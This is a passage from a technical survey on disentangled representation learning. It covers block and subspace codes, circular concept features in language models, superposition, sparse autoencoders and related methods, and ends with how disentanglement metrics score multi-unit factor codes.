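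Higgins and colleagues expect linear codes to help an agent learn the effects of its actions from less data, but the standard training methods do not necessarily produce such codes. When the researchers trained the AnnealedVAE of Burgess and colleagues on the grid world, it gave each factor one latent, roughly proportional to the factor's value. The code approximately satisfied the general definition but not the linear one, and it did not preserve the wrap-around.

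### A subspace is less than a block

Giving each factor its own subspace is a weaker requirement than giving it its own units, because many subspaces match no block of units. The subspaces need not be perpendicular. For example, the code (p + cos h, cos h, sin h) also satisfies the general definition, although its first unit mixes the two factors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any invertible linear map turns a subspace into another of the same dimension, even when it changes lengths and angles. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) connects the definition to a theorem that gives perpendicular subspaces under the further assumption that the transformations preserve the lengths of codes.

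Someone working with individual units can remove hue from code 2 by deleting two of them. In code 3, deleting any unit damages both factors, and removing hue requires a projection that involves all three units.

A linear readout works almost as well when the factors are mixed across units. In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an ideal code from the true factor values and multiplied it by a random invertible matrix. The code's DCI disentanglement score, which measures how close each unit comes to encoding a single factor, fell from 0.99 to 0.18. Simple linear models could still predict the factors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 and a classification accuracy of 1.00.

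### Why rotations in three dimensions stay together

Rotations about the x, y and z axes interfere with one another, since the order in which they are applied affects the result. This makes it hard to treat them as separate factors of an object's orientation, though the split seems natural because each set of rotations is a group and together they can produce any orientation.

Two rotations can produce different orientations depending on their order. If an arrow points along the z axis, a quarter turn about the x axis lays it along the y axis, and a quarter turn about the y axis then leaves it there. If the turn about the y axis comes first, it lays the arrow along the x axis, and the turn about the x axis then leaves it there.

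Suppose that rotations about each axis had their own subspace. Each turn would change only its own part of the code, so two turns about different axes would produce the same code in either order, even though the order can change the object's final orientation. A code that distinguishes these orientations must therefore keep all the rotations in one subspace. It can still separate orientation from colour, because rotating an object and changing its colour give the same result in either order.

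### Methods that build the blocks in

The definition describes a finished code but not how to learn one. Several methods build the blocks into the network or its training, and some are older than the definition.

In the transforming autoencoder of Hinton and colleagues (2011), the code consists of small sets of units called capsules. Each capsule outputs the probability that a certain visual pattern is present, along with numbers for the pattern's pose, such as its horizontal and vertical position. Training uses pairs of pictures that differ by a known shift. The program adds that shift to the position values of every capsule, and the capsules must then generate the shifted picture, each contributing in proportion to its probability. They can do this only if the position values track position. Because the shift must be known, Higgins and colleagues list this among the methods that require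 the factors to be known in advance.

Later capsule networks arrange capsules in layers and route the outputs of capsules that represent parts to capsules that represent wholes. Wang and colleagues caution that this structure does not guarantee disentangled capsules. They point to β-CapsNet, which limits the information in the capsules and disentangled factors better than the original capsule network or the β-VAE.

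**Independent subspace analysis.** This older, linear method looks for weighted sums of the inputs and sorts them into blocks. It requires statistical independence between blocks but not inside them:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_K), where each z_k is a vector.

Code 2 meets this condition if position and hue are independent, even though cos h and sin h depend on each other. In 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied the method to small patches of natural photographs. Units in the same block learned to respond to edges with similar positions and orientations but different phases (offsets of the light and dark bands). The sum of a block's squared activations indicates that the edge is present, and the individual activations preserve its phase.

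Object-centric models give each object in a scene its own vector, often called a slot. This can be necessary because a code with one position block and one hue block can record that a scene's two discs are "left and right" and "red and blue", but not which disc is which colour. A slot keeps the hue and position of one disc together. Because a slot groups units by object rather than by factor, it may mix that object's factors. Some models that Wang and colleagues review therefore divide each object's vector again, for example into shape and pose.

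**Separate encoders.** DRNET, another model in the survey, uses one encoder for the content of a video, which stays the same over time, and another for the pose, which changes. Training imposes three demands:

- The decoder must reconstruct a later frame from an earlier frame's content vector and the later frame's pose vector.
- The content vectors of the two frames must be similar.
- The pose vector should carry no information about the content.

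Without the last requirement, the pose vector could store the whole frame, because giving each factor its own vector does not by itself keep out information about other factors.

*Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) applies the idea from Higgins and colleagues to a model that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. A designer lists the units that each action should not change, and training penalises any predicted change in them. This produces blocks of whole units, but only if the designer knows which units to list. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead has the network learn both which part of its code a transformation changes and how the transformation changes it.

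### Replacing each number with a vector

Yang and colleagues tested whether one-number methods improve when a vector replaces each number. To convert a VAE, they made three changes:

1. For each latent, the encoder outputs D means instead of one. All D entries share a standard deviation.
2. The program averages the KL charge over the D entries, so a longer vector does not automatically cost more.
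3. The total correlation penalty applies between vectors. In FactorVAE, the program shuffles whole vectors across the batch, so the discriminator can detect dependence between vectors but has no reason to penalise it inside them.

β-TCVAE needed an approximation. The program computes the total correlation among the first entries of all the vectors, then among the second entries, and so on, and averages the results. This misses any dependence between, say, the first entry of one vector and the second entry of another.

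They also converted a structural autoencoder, which relies on the design of its decoder instead of a penalty. VCT, their own earlier model, already used vectors, so they made a one-number version of it. They trained each model on a tenth of the factor combinations in a data set and tested it on the rest. For the test, they used 500 labelled examples to fit simple linear models that predict the factors from the code. The table gives average results on Shapes3D, with the one-number version first and the vector version second.

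| Method | DCI disentanglement | R² on new combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| VCT | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

Every method generalised better with vectors, often by a wide margin. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm, R² also rose for every method, by between 0.23 and 0.35. Vectors did not reliably improve disentanglement. On Shapes3D, only FactorVAE's DCI score improved, and β-TCVAE's fell by half, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the approximation. On MPI3D, the score fell for three of the four methods and hardly changed for VCT. They conclude that vectors are the key to both disentanglement and generalisation, but their results support this mainly for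 generalisation.

Even there, some of the benefit seems to come from extra capacity rather than from the blocks. When Yang and colleagues enlarged a plain autoencoder, which has no blocks, from 10 units to as many as 640, its generalisation also improved. They also tried filling each vector with copies of a single learned number, and no score changed, so greater length alone does not raise the scores.

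### Circles in language models

Large language models are trained without specifying which concepts should share a block, so their activations are a useful test of whether concepts need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that cannot be broken down into simpler ones. They call a concept's code a "feature", which may have several dimensions. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time.

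Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts. A code with one direction for each breed of dog has parts that are never active together. Points spread around a circle fit neither description, because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign, whichever perpendicular axes one chooses.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They clustered entries that point in similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

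A circle can appear in a plot without the model using it in its computation, so Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, respectively. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it also has the circles.

They then intervened on the two better models. They found a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with its activations for the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the activation to points on and off the circle, and the answers suggested that the angle determines which day the model uses. Phrases such as "very early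 on Monday" landed nearer to Sunday, so positions between the days are also meaningful.

This is good evidence that some concepts need at least two dimensions, but not that they have their own units. The circle lies in a plane of activation space, like the hue circle in code 3. Engels and colleagues suppose that a layer holds many more of these low-dimensional codes than it has units, in subspaces that overlap slightly. They found few other multi-dimensional concepts that they could interpret, and they could not tell whether this was a limit of their method or of the models.

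In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also report curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours form a bowl-like surface, with hue changing around it. Moving an activation gradually from one value to another changed the model's predictions smoothly. Since sparse autoencoders spread each of these surfaces over many dictionary entries, Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret groups of entries together. But multi-dimensional concepts may still be a minority. In one layer of Qwen 3.5, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that most learned latents had very few dimensions, though a long tail had more complex shapes.

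### Where the circles come from

The circles may come from a symmetry in the text that models learn from. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied how often pairs of months appear near each other, compared with chance. To a good approximation, this depends only on the number of months between them, so the rate for January and February is about the same as for November and December.

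They proved what follows for simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from these pair counts. If the counts have this symmetry exactly, the table of counts has the same row in every line, shifted by one place each time. The principal directions of such a table are sines and cosines. Month m therefore gets the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

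where the counts determine a₁, a₂ and so on. The first pair forms the circle. The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons and carry the same information.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to other symmetry groups. For three-dimensional rotations, the proof predicts blocks of 3, 5, 7 and more numbers, none of which can be split into smaller blocks that rotations keep separate. They reanalysed seven language models' activations for stars and other celestial objects, and in five of the models they found blocks of 3, 5 and 7 in the predicted order. This fits the argument that rotations in three dimensions have to share a subspace. The proofs cover only the simpler embedding models, so the match with large language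 models is an empirical finding.

### Objections to blocks

Putting every factor in one block is the easiest way to meet the requirement for separate blocks. A block called "identity" could mix face shape, age and hair colour as thoroughly as any entangled code. The definition allows this because it depends on how someone chooses to split the symmetry group into subgroups. If they treat all changes in position as one subgroup, the two position axes may point in any direction within their subspace. Several proofs that factors can be recovered likewise guarantee only the recovery of whole blocks, not the individual numbers inside them.

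One reply is to keep a group of units together only if it cannot be split further. Hue and rotations in three dimensions would pass this test, but "identity" might not. Engels and colleagues' test for irreducibility is a practical version, but it depends on the statistics of the data, so two separate factors that always occur together, such as a fruit's colour and ripeness, could look like one irreducible concept.

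The size of each block is also a choice. In some cases symmetry sets a minimum, such as two real numbers for hue in a linear code, but a learned code may use more. In the text corpus that Storan and colleagues analysed, the months occupied two clear circles and so took at least four numbers, although the time of year is a single factor. This code would score lower on metrics that reward compactness, meaning one unit per factor. Yang and colleagues tried vectors of 1, 2, 32 and 64 numbers in VAEs. Generalisation improved with length up to 32 but was slightly worse at 64. Blocks that are too large may also encode information about other factors.

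The most serious difficulty is deciding which split of the group is the right one. Suppose the disc's line wraps round, so that position is also an angle, and the code is

(cos p, sin p, cos(h − p), sin(h − p)).

The code is perfectly disentangled with respect to another split of the same group of transformations, although it looks entangled because its last two units depend on both factors. In this split, one subgroup changes position and hue together by equal angles, which leaves h − p unchanged. The other subgroup changes hue alone, which leaves p unchanged.

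Higgins and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition, which they do not define. They also warn that a cycle of N steps may split further when N is not prime, but only some such cycles do. A cycle of 12 hues splits into cycles of 3 and 4. Their own example, a cycle of 4, does not split into two cycles of 2, because making any move twice in such a pair returns to the start, while taking one step twice in a cycle of 4 does not.

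They suggest that an agent could find the natural split by acting and observing what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, makes moving an object upwards different from moving it sideways. This could work for position and perhaps for colour. It is less clear how it would work for a person's identity, the usual example of a factor that needs a whole vector, since no familiar action turns one person into another and back.

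## The view that concepts share neurons and can be separated afterwards

Giving each factor its own unit or block requires at least as many units as factors. This is easy for drawings with five factors, but a language model needs a great many concepts, most of them rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence. Such a person presumably comes up in far fewer than one in a million tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. A unit reserved for that person would be inactive almost all the time.

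The third view is that a network uses its units better when concepts share them. Few concepts are active at once, so overlapping groups of units seldom interfere, and a second model can separate the concepts after training. The original network can therefore be trained without an extra penalty like the one that made the β-VAE's pictures blurry.

### Coarse coding

The efficiency argument goes back to the 1986 chapter in which Hinton and colleagues contrasted local and distributed codes. A unit that is either on or off carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. If it is on 1% of the time, it carries about 0.08 bits.

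Their remedy, coarse coding, makes each unit respond to a wide range of items. Suppose a network must encode a dot's position on a plane. A local code divides the plane into small separate zones, each with its own unit. A coarse code uses large overlapping circles, and the dot must lie where the circles of all the active units overlap. The code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. Larger circles put more edges in the dot's path, so the code gives its position more precisely. In k dimensions, with n units whose zones have radius r, accuracy is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate.

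This works only if few items are present at once. When many dots are close together, each circle contains several, and different arrangements produce the same pattern of active units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest zones about as wide as the distance between items present at the same time. Nearby items also activate similar sets of units, so they have similar effects on the rest of the network, which helps only if the task requires similar responses to them.

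A coarse-coded unit responds to items that resemble one another. Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so resemblance does not explain their responses.

### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic units with the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space and uses more directions than it has units. An N-dimensional space can contain at most N mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap. When one concept is active, those that overlap with it also appear slightly active, which is called interference.

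Units can respond to several concepts without superposition. Every unit in code 3 responds to both position and hue, but the factors take up only three dimensions and the code has three units, so a rotation separates them completely. In superposition, there are more concepts than dimensions, so no rotation can separate them completely.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest useful example has three concepts and two neurons. The concepts have the directions

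- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−1/2, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−1/2, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The directions have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the concepts have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the two neurons hold x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them.

To read out a concept, the network multiplies the code by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, then sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

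| Active concepts, each at strength 1 | Code | Readouts | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Clipping recovers a single active concept perfectly because all the interference is negative. With two active concepts, it recovers the right ones but at half their strength. With all three active at equal strength, the code is the same as when none is active.

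Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts are active. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The average squared error of the triangle code, summed over the three concepts, is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving concepts 1 and 2 a neuron each and always guessing the average value p for concept 3 results in an error of p(1 − p). The triangle code has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. Its error is 0.004 at p = 0.05, compared with 0.048 for the alternative, and 0.56 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.25.

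Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in small trained networks. Their model compresses a list of concept strengths x into fewer units and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the concepts' directions and b contains adjustable offsets. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative offset lets it remove small positive interference too. With 20 concepts of decreasing importance and five units, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when concepts were active all the time. As concepts became active less often, it stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. With two units and five equally important concepts, each concept active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

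Networks can also compute with concepts stored this way. In another experiment, a network had to output the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. The direct method takes two neurons per input, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would serve only 20 inputs. When most inputs were zero at any one time, the trained network approximated the absolute values of more than 40 inputs. These experiments show that superposition can occur. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric patterns would.

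### When a code has only one reading

Whether a code contains enough information to determine the active concepts, by clipping or any other method, depends on the spark of the matrix W. The spark is the smallest number of columns of W that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when each is multiplied by a suitable nonzero weight.

For the triangle, no two directions lie on the same line, so any two columns are independent. All three together are dependent because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

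If at most k concepts are active, the code always determines their strengths when

spark(W) > 2k.

To see why, suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active concepts, produce the same code. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero weights, and the corresponding columns, multiplied by those weights, sum to zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k. If the spark is 2k or less, a dependent set of columns can be split into two groups of at most k that produce the same code with suitable strengths, so recovery is no longer unique.

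With k = 1, the triangle meets the condition, since 3 > 2. With k = 2, it fails, since 3 < 4. The code for concepts 1 and 2 together is

w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, 0.87) = −w₃,

which is also the code for concept 3 at strength −1. Only the rule that strengths cannot be negative excludes the second reading. Given that rule and a limit of two active concepts, exact recovery is possible: subtract the smallest readout from all three and multiply by 2/3. The readouts 1/2, 1/2 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0. This takes more computation than clipping each readout separately.

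The condition assumes that W is known, and it does not give the number of concepts that fit into a large network. To limit that number, Elhage and colleagues use a bound from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If n concepts are each active a fraction p of the time, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to −n p ln p. For a fixed p, the number of concepts that fit therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of units. The limit on concepts per unit is higher for rarer concepts, and it rises nearly sevenfold when p falls from 1% to 0.1%.

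### How sparse autoencoders separate concepts

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions or even how many there are. Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without superposition, and found that a penalty on activations achieved this in their small models but increased their error. They also considered leaving the network unchanged and searching its activations for the directions afterwards, which is what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does.

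An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of a larger network, which stays fixed. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the basic version. For an activation vector x, it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The vector a has more entries than x, and most of them should be zero.
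2. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.
3. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

Each column of W_dec is a direction in a learned dictionary. These directions are the SAE's features, and aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to each feature's activation, and λ sets its weight.

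On the triangle code, a perfect SAE would have w₁, w₂ and w₃ as its three dictionary entries. The activations (1 + t, 1 + t, t) reconstruct the code for concepts 1 and 2 exactly for any t ≥ 0. Their total is 2 + 3t, so the penalty favours t = 0, where only two features are active. But the encoder cannot always produce the activations that the penalty favours, because it clips each feature's score separately.

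The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose one concept is active at strength 1 and its dictionary entry has length 1. If the SAE assigns the feature an activation of a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

A Top-K SAE avoids this problem by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps only the K highest scores for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. A feature with a positive score, which would be active in a ReLU SAE, therefore stays off if K others score higher.

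SAEs and β-VAEs are both autoencoders that charge for using their codes, but they make nearly opposite assumptions about the data.

| | β-VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | usually pictures | activations of a trained network |
| Size of the code | a few latents, such as ten for dSprites | more features than the layer has units |
| Pressure during training | β times the KL penalty | an L1 penalty or a limit of K active features |
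| Preferred code | few latents, independent of one another | many features, few of them active at once |
| Role in the network | its code is the network's own | it describes a code that already exists |

The β-VAE's assumptions suit factors that every picture has, such as position and size, while the SAE's assumptions suit concepts that are usually absent, such as a particular person or a chemical element. The priors that Bengio and colleagues listed cover both kinds. An SAE's loss has no term for statistical dependence between features, so two features may often or always be active together.

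An SAE's dictionary may also lack the concept that a researcher wants to study. Cirillo and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem for anyone who wants to suppress an unwanted concept. Two further questions are whether SAE features stay the same across training runs and whether people can control them individually.

Even a perfect dictionary would leave the interference in the network's weights. In the triangle, the readout of concept 1 has a weight of −1/2 on concept 2, even if the two concepts are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example.

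### Concepts where two features fire together

Researchers usually interpret SAE features one at a time. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that some concepts become visible only when several features, which they call SAE neurons, fire together. This resembles coarse coding, in which each active unit responds to a broad zone and the item lies where those zones overlap.

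They define a concept as a set of examples. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Several features are all active together only in a region enclosed by several such boundaries, which is always convex: it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a finite set of examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that:

- one feature can isolate a concept exactly when a single flat boundary separates its examples from all others;
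- several features can isolate it exactly when no other example lies in its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the concept's own examples.

A concept in the middle of several others needs more than one feature. No number of ReLU features can isolate a concept whose examples form a ring around those of another concept.

They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 when a region contains all of a concept's examples and no others. For a surrounded concept in synthetic data, the score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU feature to 0.887 with seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.446 to 0.768 with five. In ReLU SAEs, 13 of 15 concepts were matched best by more than one feature. But when Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 were matched best by a single Top-K feature. Competition between features already gives a Top-K feature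 a more complicated region, so whether features need to be combined depends partly on the type of SAE.

They also looked for new concepts in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They chose 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they gave another language model 30 tokens that activated both features and 30 that did not, and had it write a short rule for the difference. They then tested whether the rule picked out the right tokens from a new sample.

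For 37 of the 120 pairs (31%), the rule had an F1 score above 0.7. A language model then compared these intersections with the separate features:

| Result | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The intersection is the obvious common meaning | 14 | names from antiquity and words for "outdated" give words about ancient times |
| It captures part of what the features share | 16 | |
| It is a concept that neither feature suggests | 7 | forms of "add" and verbs of sorting give verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete" |

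The overlap between two features was almost never a feature itself. The tokens that activated only one of the two had no clear meaning, since rules for them did no better than chance. So the overlap can be easier to interpret than the rest of either feature.

But most of the frequent overlaps did not produce a clear concept. Six pairs had no describable pattern, even among features that fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Combinations that people chose also had mixed results. For capitalised words with a leading space, an intersection of two features scored above 0.7 in 36% of the SAEs, while no single feature did in any SAE. For two-letter beginnings such as "st", intersecting the features for the two letters almost never worked. All these tests used isolated tokens, so they could not detect concepts that depend on context.

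Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a shape they share. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a neuron may have one coherent meaning that people have no word for. On this reading, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic, or mixing several concepts, depends on the list of concepts used, and some neurons may not need to be separated.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

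SAE reconstructions are approximate, so a network that runs on them usually performs somewhat worse. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, describe a method that instead splits each neuron into subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. It assumes that different concepts activate a neuron through different units in the layer before:

1. The program collects the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
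2. For each region, it multiplies every incoming activation by its weight, which gives that input's contribution to the neuron. It then clusters regions with similar patterns of contributions, and each cluster becomes a subunit.
3. It divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. If some clusters rely on an input clearly more than the rest do, their subunits receive its whole weight. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.
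4. Adding the subunits gives back the original neuron.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, 3, 1) and responds to dogs through the first input and to violins through the second. The third input contributes equally to both. The neuron can be split into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). For a picture with inputs (1, 0, 1), the subunits produce 2.5 and 0.5, which sum to 3, the same as the original neuron's output.

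Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, an image network, with eight times as many subunits or features as original neurons. In the table below, coherence measures how similar a unit's most activating images are. Predictability measures how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation across the whole dataset. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly from the reconstructed activations.

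| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy (%) | Variance reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Top-K SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

Perfect reconstruction does not show that the subunits are meaningful, because any division of the weights would add up to the original neuron. The evidence that they are meaningful is in the first two columns, where DUNE leads, though an older matrix method ranked slightly higher when language models judged coherence.

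DUNE also lacks some of the properties that make SAEs easy to interpret. Many subunits are active at once, and some have negative values. Since the method treats each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. DUNE therefore makes individual neurons easier to interpret but doesn't produce a compact list of the concepts in a layer.

### Codes that are designed to be shared

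SAEs and DUNE separate concepts in networks not designed for this. A designer can also choose in advance how concepts will share units, so that a fixed operation can separate them. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) train an autoencoder to encode unlabelled pictures this way.

A holographic reduced representation stores pairs of vectors in a single vector of the same length. For the disc, it could be

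z = s_position ⊗ v_left + s_hue ⊗ v_red.

The vectors s, called symbols, label the factors, and the vectors v hold the factors' values. The operation ⊗, called binding, is circular convolution. Entry j of s ⊗ v is the sum of the products of entries of s and v whose positions add up to j, with positions wrapping around at the end. Each entry of z therefore depends on every entry of all four vectors. Binding z with an approximate inverse of s_hue returns v_red plus noise. The noise from the other pair doesn't resemble a meaningful value because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular.

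The designer fixes the number of symbols and draws them at random, and they stay the same throughout training. The rest of the process works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a picture into a vector z.
2. The program unbinds z with each symbol, and a small network reduces the noise in the results.
3. It replaces each result with the nearest vector from a learned list, called a codebook.
4. It binds these values to their symbols again and adds them up, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from the sum.

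A symbol and its value form a slot, and nothing in training assigns a particular factor to a slot. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues show that the noisy values retrieved from different slots become nearly independent as the vectors get longer, and argue that this makes the encoder more likely to put different factors in different slots.

As in superposition, sharing adds noise, and with m slots the noise in each retrieved value is about m times as strong as the signal. If the vectors have d entries, the code can carry at most (md/2) ln(1 + 1/m) nats about the picture, and the size of the codebook may lower this limit. The limit is 0.35d nats for one slot and 0.47d for nine slots together, and it never exceeds 0.5d, so extra slots mostly divide the same capacity into smaller parts.

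The table gives average scores on four sets of computer-generated or staged scenes. InfoM, like DCI disentanglement, is higher when each latent or slot represents only one factor.

| Model | InfoM (modularity) | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| QLAE | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Holographic model | 0.68 | 0.67 |

VQ-VAE and QLAE also restrict their codes to a limited set of learned values, but they do not bind them to symbols. Both score much closer to the holographic model on DCI disentanglement than the β-VAE does, so the restriction to discrete values may account for much of the holographic model's improvement over the β-VAE. QLAE also had a higher modularity score than the holographic model on pictures of a real robot arm (0.56 against 0.51).

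Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also replaced the value in one slot with the value from a second picture and decoded the result. In their examples, this usually changed only one property of the scene, whereas swaps in QLAE sometimes altered unrelated properties. Individual numbers in the holographic code don't each affect a single property, because every number helps store every slot.

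## How disentanglement is scored, and whether group codes should lose points

Researchers used to judge disentanglement mainly by eye, changing one unit at a time and watching the decoder's pictures. Scores have since become standard for data sets that come with the true value of every factor. But the scores measure different properties, and the choice of score often decides whether a code with several units per factor counts as disentangled. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguish three properties:

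- **Modularity:** each unit carries information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor occupies as few units as possible, ideally one.
- **Explicitness:** a model can recover the factors' values from the code.

The view that each factor should have its own block requires only modularity, while the view that each should have its own unit also requires compactness.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

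Higgins and colleagues introduced a score along with the β-VAE. It tests whether some units stay constant when a factor does:

1. The program picks a factor and draws pairs of pictures that share its value but differ at random in the other factors.
2. It encodes each pair as c and c′ and averages the absolute differences |c − c′| over a batch of pairs, separately for each unit.
3. A linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared. The score is its accuracy on new batches.

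The FactorVAE score, by Kim and Mnih, uses variances instead. All pictures in a batch share one factor's value, and the program finds the unit with the smallest ratio

Var(cᵢ within the batch) / Var(cᵢ over all the data).

A majority vote assigns each unit to the factor for which it most often has the smallest ratio. The score is the share of batches this rule matches to the right factor.

Neither score penalises blocks. In code 2 for the disc, (p, cos h, sin h), both hue units stay constant when hue does, and either is enough to identify the factor. But the β-VAE score can be high even when units mix factors. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code in which every unit was an equal mixture of two factors, and it scored 1. Each factor affected a different pair of units, so the classifier could identify the factor from the pair that changed least.

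### Scores that compare every unit with every factor

Most other scores start with a table that relates each of the L units c₁, …, c_L to each of the K factors v₁, …, v_K.

**Mutual information gap (MIG).** Chen and colleagues measure the mutual information I between each unit and each factor, and divide by the factor's entropy H, the information needed to specify its value:

MIG = average over factors of [I(best unit; vⱼ) − I(second-best unit; vⱼ)] / H(vⱼ)

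**Separated attribute predictability (SAP).** Kumar and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts factor j from unit i alone. Sᵢⱼ is the share of variance it explains, or a classifier's accuracy if the factor is a category:

SAP = average over factors of (highest Sᵢⱼ − second-highest Sᵢⱼ)

**Modularity score.** Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, find the factor v_b about which a unit carries the most information and compare it with the others:

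modularity of unit i = 1 − Σ I(cᵢ; vⱼ)² / [(K − 1) × I(cᵢ; v_b)²], summing over all factors except v_b

The score is the average over units.

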